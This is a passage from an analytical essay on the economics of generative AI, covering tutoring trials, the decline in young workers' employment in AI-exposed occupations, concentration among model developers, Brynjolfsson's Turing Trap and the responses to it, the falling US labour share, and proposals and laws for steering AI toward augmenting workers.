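For beginners, who have no habits to lose, the question is whether they learn. Two randomised trials of AI tutors are fairly encouraging. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or a tutor without restrictions. The tutor helped them learn and did not stop them reading. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 American middle-school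 students, found that those with AI support worked through mathematics problems more slowly and tried fewer, but got a higher share of them right. The researchers argue that such tutoring helps only if students use it to reason through their mistakes and not to avoid effort.

### Fewer first jobs

People learn much of their trade at work, so AI could also erode skills by reducing the number of jobs for beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10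 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people for the exposed jobs, and have not dismissed more of them. Base pay has hardly changed, although the records omit bonuses and shares. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people used the Claude chatbot mostly to do tasks for them. It did not show the same decline where people used Claude mostly to help with their own work, which supports Rotman's emphasis on how employers use the technology.

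Something other than AI may explain part of the gap. Interest rates rose in 2022, remote work made it harder to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of the graduates who usually take exposed jobs. The researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for each of these in turn:

| Adjustment | Employment gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
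|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, and adjusting for remote work changes it only a little. Adjusting for education halves it, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But the education adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the sort of knowledge people get from courses and textbooks. The true figure could lie between the adjusted and unadjusted ones, or outside that range if the researchers have missed something.

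The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground, and by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs. They kept falling for more than three years afterward, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

A more serious problem is that the payroll figures may not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in a large national survey, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the decline. The evidence for trouble in young people's office jobs is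 fairly strong, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to all young Americans in exposed work.

Customer support is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen, and novices there gained most from an AI assistant. These findings are compatible because an assistant that makes beginners productive sooner gives a company a reason to hire them, but also lets it answer the same number of customers with fewer people. Later models can also answer many customers alone. The pay figures are harder to explain. In Autor and Thompson's theory, when a machine takes an occupation's simpler tasks, employment should fall but the remaining workers' wages should rise. So far young workers' base pay has not responded, though wages may just be slow to adjust.

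If AI is causing companies to hire fewer beginners, the damage to skills will take years to appear. Experienced workers have so far kept their jobs, perhaps because they know things that aren't in any manual, many of which they learned in junior jobs. A company that stops hiring beginners can still recruit people trained elsewhere, but this stops working if its competitors stop hiring beginners too.

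## Who controls the technology and whether its direction can be chosen

Rotman feared that a few technology companies would determine the effects of generative AI by default. Whether they will depends on how many companies can afford to build the strongest models, and on whether anyone else has the power and a reason to push the technology in another direction.

### Why few companies build large models

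A large language model costs a great deal to train and very little to use. Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the computing power to train Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra cost $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 word fragments. To recover a training cost like Gemini Ultra's, a developer with one million customers needs $130 from each, while a developer with 100 million needs only $1.30. The larger developer can therefore undercut a smaller one whose model is just as good.

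Spending on computing for the most advanced models has roughly tripled every year, according to another estimate they cite. At that rate, the cost of a training run rises from $130 million to nearly $4 billion in three years. Unless sales grow as fast, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

Newcomers also need chips, data and engineers. Nvidia had about 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Google and Meta can train models on what people post on YouTube and Facebook, while 79% of American news sites were blocking the programs that OpenAI uses to collect text. Good engineers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful. Most developers rent that power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also invest in them and sometimes compete with them. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that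 it could use this position against OpenAI once it had its own models.

Yet they found fierce competition. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing text by 92%. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

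In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Most buyers can therefore choose among several suppliers, although very few organisations could train a leading model themselves.

The choice may not last. Korinek and Vipra point out that online platforms also competed at a loss for years before most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Language models lack one of the forces that led to those monopolies, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But they may have a stronger one, because a developer with a better model can use it to build the next model faster. AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, and it now writes most of the code at the leading developers. These developers also have stronger, unreleased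 models that competitors cannot rent.

### Coyle's public alternative

Diane Coyle argued for public involvement in a February 2023 column that Diplomatic Courier reprinted. She expected the cost of computing to keep competitors out, and feared that one or two companies would dominate generative AI "like every digital market before it". She suggested that democratic governments could set up a joint body, "a CERN for generative AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, to develop ways of preventing fakery and other online harms. Or they could pay for a competitor to the commercial models, with a different business model and incentives.

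The proposed laboratory for studying fakery would leave the market as it is, whereas a public competitor could offer hospitals or schools tools that no company finds profitable. But the competitor would have to keep up with training costs that triple every year, and a public model two years out of date would attract few users. The closest thing to a public competitor so far is probably Apertus, an open model that two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. It is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

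Coyle herself considered the main objection, that free models might keep the market competitive without government help, as the Firefox browser and the Android operating system had done. Android is an awkward example because it belongs to Google, and open-weight models also depend on the companies that release them. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earns its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business. Such a company can stop releasing models at any time. Users would keep the old ones, but most could not afford to train a successor.

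Open models and competition have so far done more to keep prices down than Coyle expected. They have much less influence on the kind of AI that companies build, because competing developers sell to the same employers, many of whom want to spend less on wages.

### How the Turing Trap works

If developers keep giving those employers replacements for their staff, Brynjolfsson expects workers to end up in the Turing Trap. The argument in Brynjolfsson (2022), *The Turing Trap*, goes roughly as follows:

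1. Researchers try to imitate people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, and much of the field has treated human abilities as its target ever since.
2. Employers use the resulting machines to replace workers, or can credibly threaten to.
3. Knowledge moves from workers to software. An insurance company cannot own what an experienced clerk knows about difficult claims, so it has to pay her enough to stay. It can own a program trained on her letters.
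4. Wages fall, and more of the gains go to the owners of the machines. Their wealth also brings them political influence.
5. Workers have no way to reverse this. A government could share out the income from the machines, but if the owners later persuaded it to stop, people whose work nobody needed would have nothing to withhold in protest.

Only the last step makes it a trap, since workers who lose out but keep some bargaining power can still recover.

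Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation would also create more wealth. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated all the work of his time, including herding, pottery and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but only the goods and services they already had. Most of the value created since then has come from new ones.

Brynjolfsson argues that companies need encouragement to choose augmentation because imitating people is easier. Researchers know a human ability is possible because people have it, and managers can cut a known wage bill more easily than they can invent a product. Companies also do not bear the harm that lost jobs do to families and towns. The US tax system further favors replacing workers. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll tax.

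### Whose work the machine takes over

Brynjolfsson would start by replacing the Turing test with goals that no human could meet alone. Agrawal and colleagues, economists in Toronto, doubt that new technical goals would protect jobs. They reply with a model in which a machine built to imitate people raises most workers' pay. In the model, a job has two parts, and AI takes over the part that needs a rare skill, leaving the part that almost anyone can do.

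Some invented numbers show how the model works. A lawyer at the insurance company settles $1,000 worth of disputes a day and, because lawyers are scarce, earns all of it. Two clerks can talk to customers but do not know the law, and they each earn $600 a day in other work. Then the company rents an AI that does the legal research. All three now spend the day with customers, and each settles $1,500 worth of disputes using AI that costs $600. If insurers compete for staff, each person earns the remaining $900. The lawyer loses $100 a day and each clerk gains $300, so their total daily pay rises from $2,200 to $2,700.

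Without the clerks, the outcome is closer to Brynjolfsson's, and AI can lower wages even where nobody uses it. The company would not want to replace a $1,000 arrangement with one that leaves $900, but it could threaten to do so to bargain the lawyer's pay down to $900.

The economists' best real example is London taxi drivers, who used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Free digital maps then gave everyone the same ability. Taxi drivers' earnings fell, but millions of people could now drive for companies such as Uber. Computers and the internet mostly gave people new abilities, so they should count as augmentation, but they mainly benefited people who were already well paid. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that whose work a machine takes over matters more than whether it imitates people.

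Their reply assumes that the clerks will still have work to do, but a chatbot that can both research the law and talk to customers may leave them none. It also assumes that the AI is cheap. If the AI company raises its price from $600 to $900 a day per worker, each worker is left with only $600. The clerks are then no better off than before, the lawyer has lost $400 a day, and the AI company takes the whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that owners with enough market power could do this. Competition among developers therefore matters to workers, even if it does not change what developers build, because it limits how much of the gain developers can keep.

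### The falling labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and it should fall if workers are losing bargaining power. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when pay rises. If pay rises by 2% while total income rises by 4%, a labour share of 50% drops to about 49%.

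Most of the long decline in labor's share of income cannot be due to generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate measure for nonfarm businesses fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that this share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it was already down to about 56% by 2010 and stayed mostly between 54% and 57% for the next decade and a half.

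GDN Online attributes the long decline in the labour share partly to weaker unions and to globalisation, which moved well-paid work abroad. Some of the decline may also reflect how business owners report their income. If an owner takes the same money as profit instead of salary, the labour share falls even though no one is poorer.

The latest drop is harder to explain away. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reported that the Bureau's measure fell from 55.3% at the beginning of 2025 to 52.8% five quarters later. Economists disagree about the cause. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon attributes the low share to productivity gains that mostly came before the AI boom, from older kinds of automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. Economists quoted by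 S&P Global (2026) give AI a larger role. One of them, Long of Navy Federal, says companies are spending heavily on AI and data storage and that the returns go largely to shareholders.

The breakdown by industry suggests that AI explains only part of the rise in profits. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026 profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in the information industry, which fits an AI boom. But they also rose by 292% in chemicals, which are largely drugs, and by 590% in fossil fuels. The whole economy grew by 53.5% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation.

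AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. When a company buys a billion dollars' worth of chips for a data centre, much of the money becomes the chipmaker's profit, even if the data centre never does work that people used to do. So although the Turing Trap would lower the labour share, a fall in that share is weak evidence that workers are caught in the trap.

### Who could change the direction

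Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* why they do not expect developers or employers to change course without outside pressure.

Developers build what customers will buy, and the leading developers already know how to sell automation to large companies. Start-ups often hope to sell their products to those companies or be acquired by them. Many researchers also want to build machines that are better than people at everything. OpenAI defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to what Brynjolfsson fears.

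Employers may automate even when it is wasteful. Suppose a worker produces $1,000 a day and earns $700 because her knowledge is hard to replace, though she could earn only $400 elsewhere. Her employer keeps $300. A machine that produces $900 a day and costs $500 would leave the employer $400. The employer would gain $100 and the worker would lose $300 by moving to the $400 job, so together they would be $200 a day worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at work that pays unusually well.

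Simon Johnson also appeals to employers' self-interest. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* tells managers that companies may gain a competitive advantage by using AI to expand what their staff can do. Some surely will, but if this were usually the more profitable choice, employers would need little persuasion and governments would have little reason to intervene.

Workers have the strongest motive to change the technology's direction but, in the United States, little power to do it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Workers' interests also differ, as in the insurance office, where the clerks would want the AI but the lawyer would want to keep it out.

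Governments have more influence, partly because they buy so much. Public insurance programmes pay for 43% of American health care, and taxpayers cover 92% of spending on schools. A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that did not, and within a decade the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. This is good evidence that a government can spread a technology quickly. It is less encouraging about whether a government can choose technology that workers like, since many doctors complain about the hours they spend filling in those records.

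### The proposals and the case against steering

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their example is two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 a year in the United States. One guides an untrained person through a repair. The other suggests tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and helps with further training. Both might keep aircraft flying, but the first would make the mechanic's training much less valuable.

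They make nine proposals. Four would use public money and staff: encourage suitable AI in health care and education, hire AI experts into government, fund research on how people and AI work together, and offer prizes so that officials need not pick a winner in advance. The other five would change the rules for everyone:

- **Taxes:** tax companies equally for hiring and training people and for buying equipment or software.
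- **Competition:** examine mergers more strictly and stop dominant firms from selling below cost to drive out rivals.
- **Worker voice:** give workers and unions a say in how employers use AI, including for surveillance.
- **Ownership of expertise:** give people more control over AI that companies train on their work.
- **Licensing:** relax rules that stop nurses, for example, from doing work that better tools would let them do.

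Joshua Gans, one of the Toronto economists, found the paper annoying. He argues that its definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself, because a tool that gives more people the same abilities removes the scarcity that, by Autor's own account, makes expertise pay. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such tools have mixed effects on workers. They call only one of their five types of technology unambiguously pro-worker, the type that creates new tasks. Gans replies that education also spreads abilities that used to be rare, and that nobody calls universal literacy anti-worker.

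His more practical objection is that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to workers. An AI assistant for teachers might let schools get more from their current teachers, or it might let less qualified people teach. He thinks economists should first identify something the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution. He sees no clear connection between such a failure and most of the nine proposals.

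The objection is strong against officials who would approve one product and discourage another, since even the inventors may not know which jobs a tool will change. It is much weaker against the tax proposal. If the law makes a machine cheaper than an equally productive worker, removing the difference requires no forecast about technology. Equal taxes would not favour augmentation, though, because they would raise the price of software that helps the clerks as well as software that replaces them. Stricter merger control is also easy to defend without predicting which tools will help workers, because it limits what AI companies can charge.

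### What governments have done by late 2026

The best-known new AI laws mainly address safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, as The Paypers explained in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Neither law governs whether companies use AI to help their staff or to replace them.

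Some laws regulate how employers use AI. The European Union's AI Act treats software that employers use to hire, monitor or dismiss people as high-risk, and Illinois bans employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. These rules protect people from unfair decisions by software, but they do not stop an employer from automating every job in an office. New York addresses automation a little more directly. Since March 2025 it has asked employers who announce mass layoffs to state whether automation was a cause. This may produce useful data, but it does not require employers to change their plans.

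US tax policy has moved away from what Acemoglu and colleagues want. In July 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Companies can also deduct wages immediately, but they owe payroll tax on wages and none on machines.
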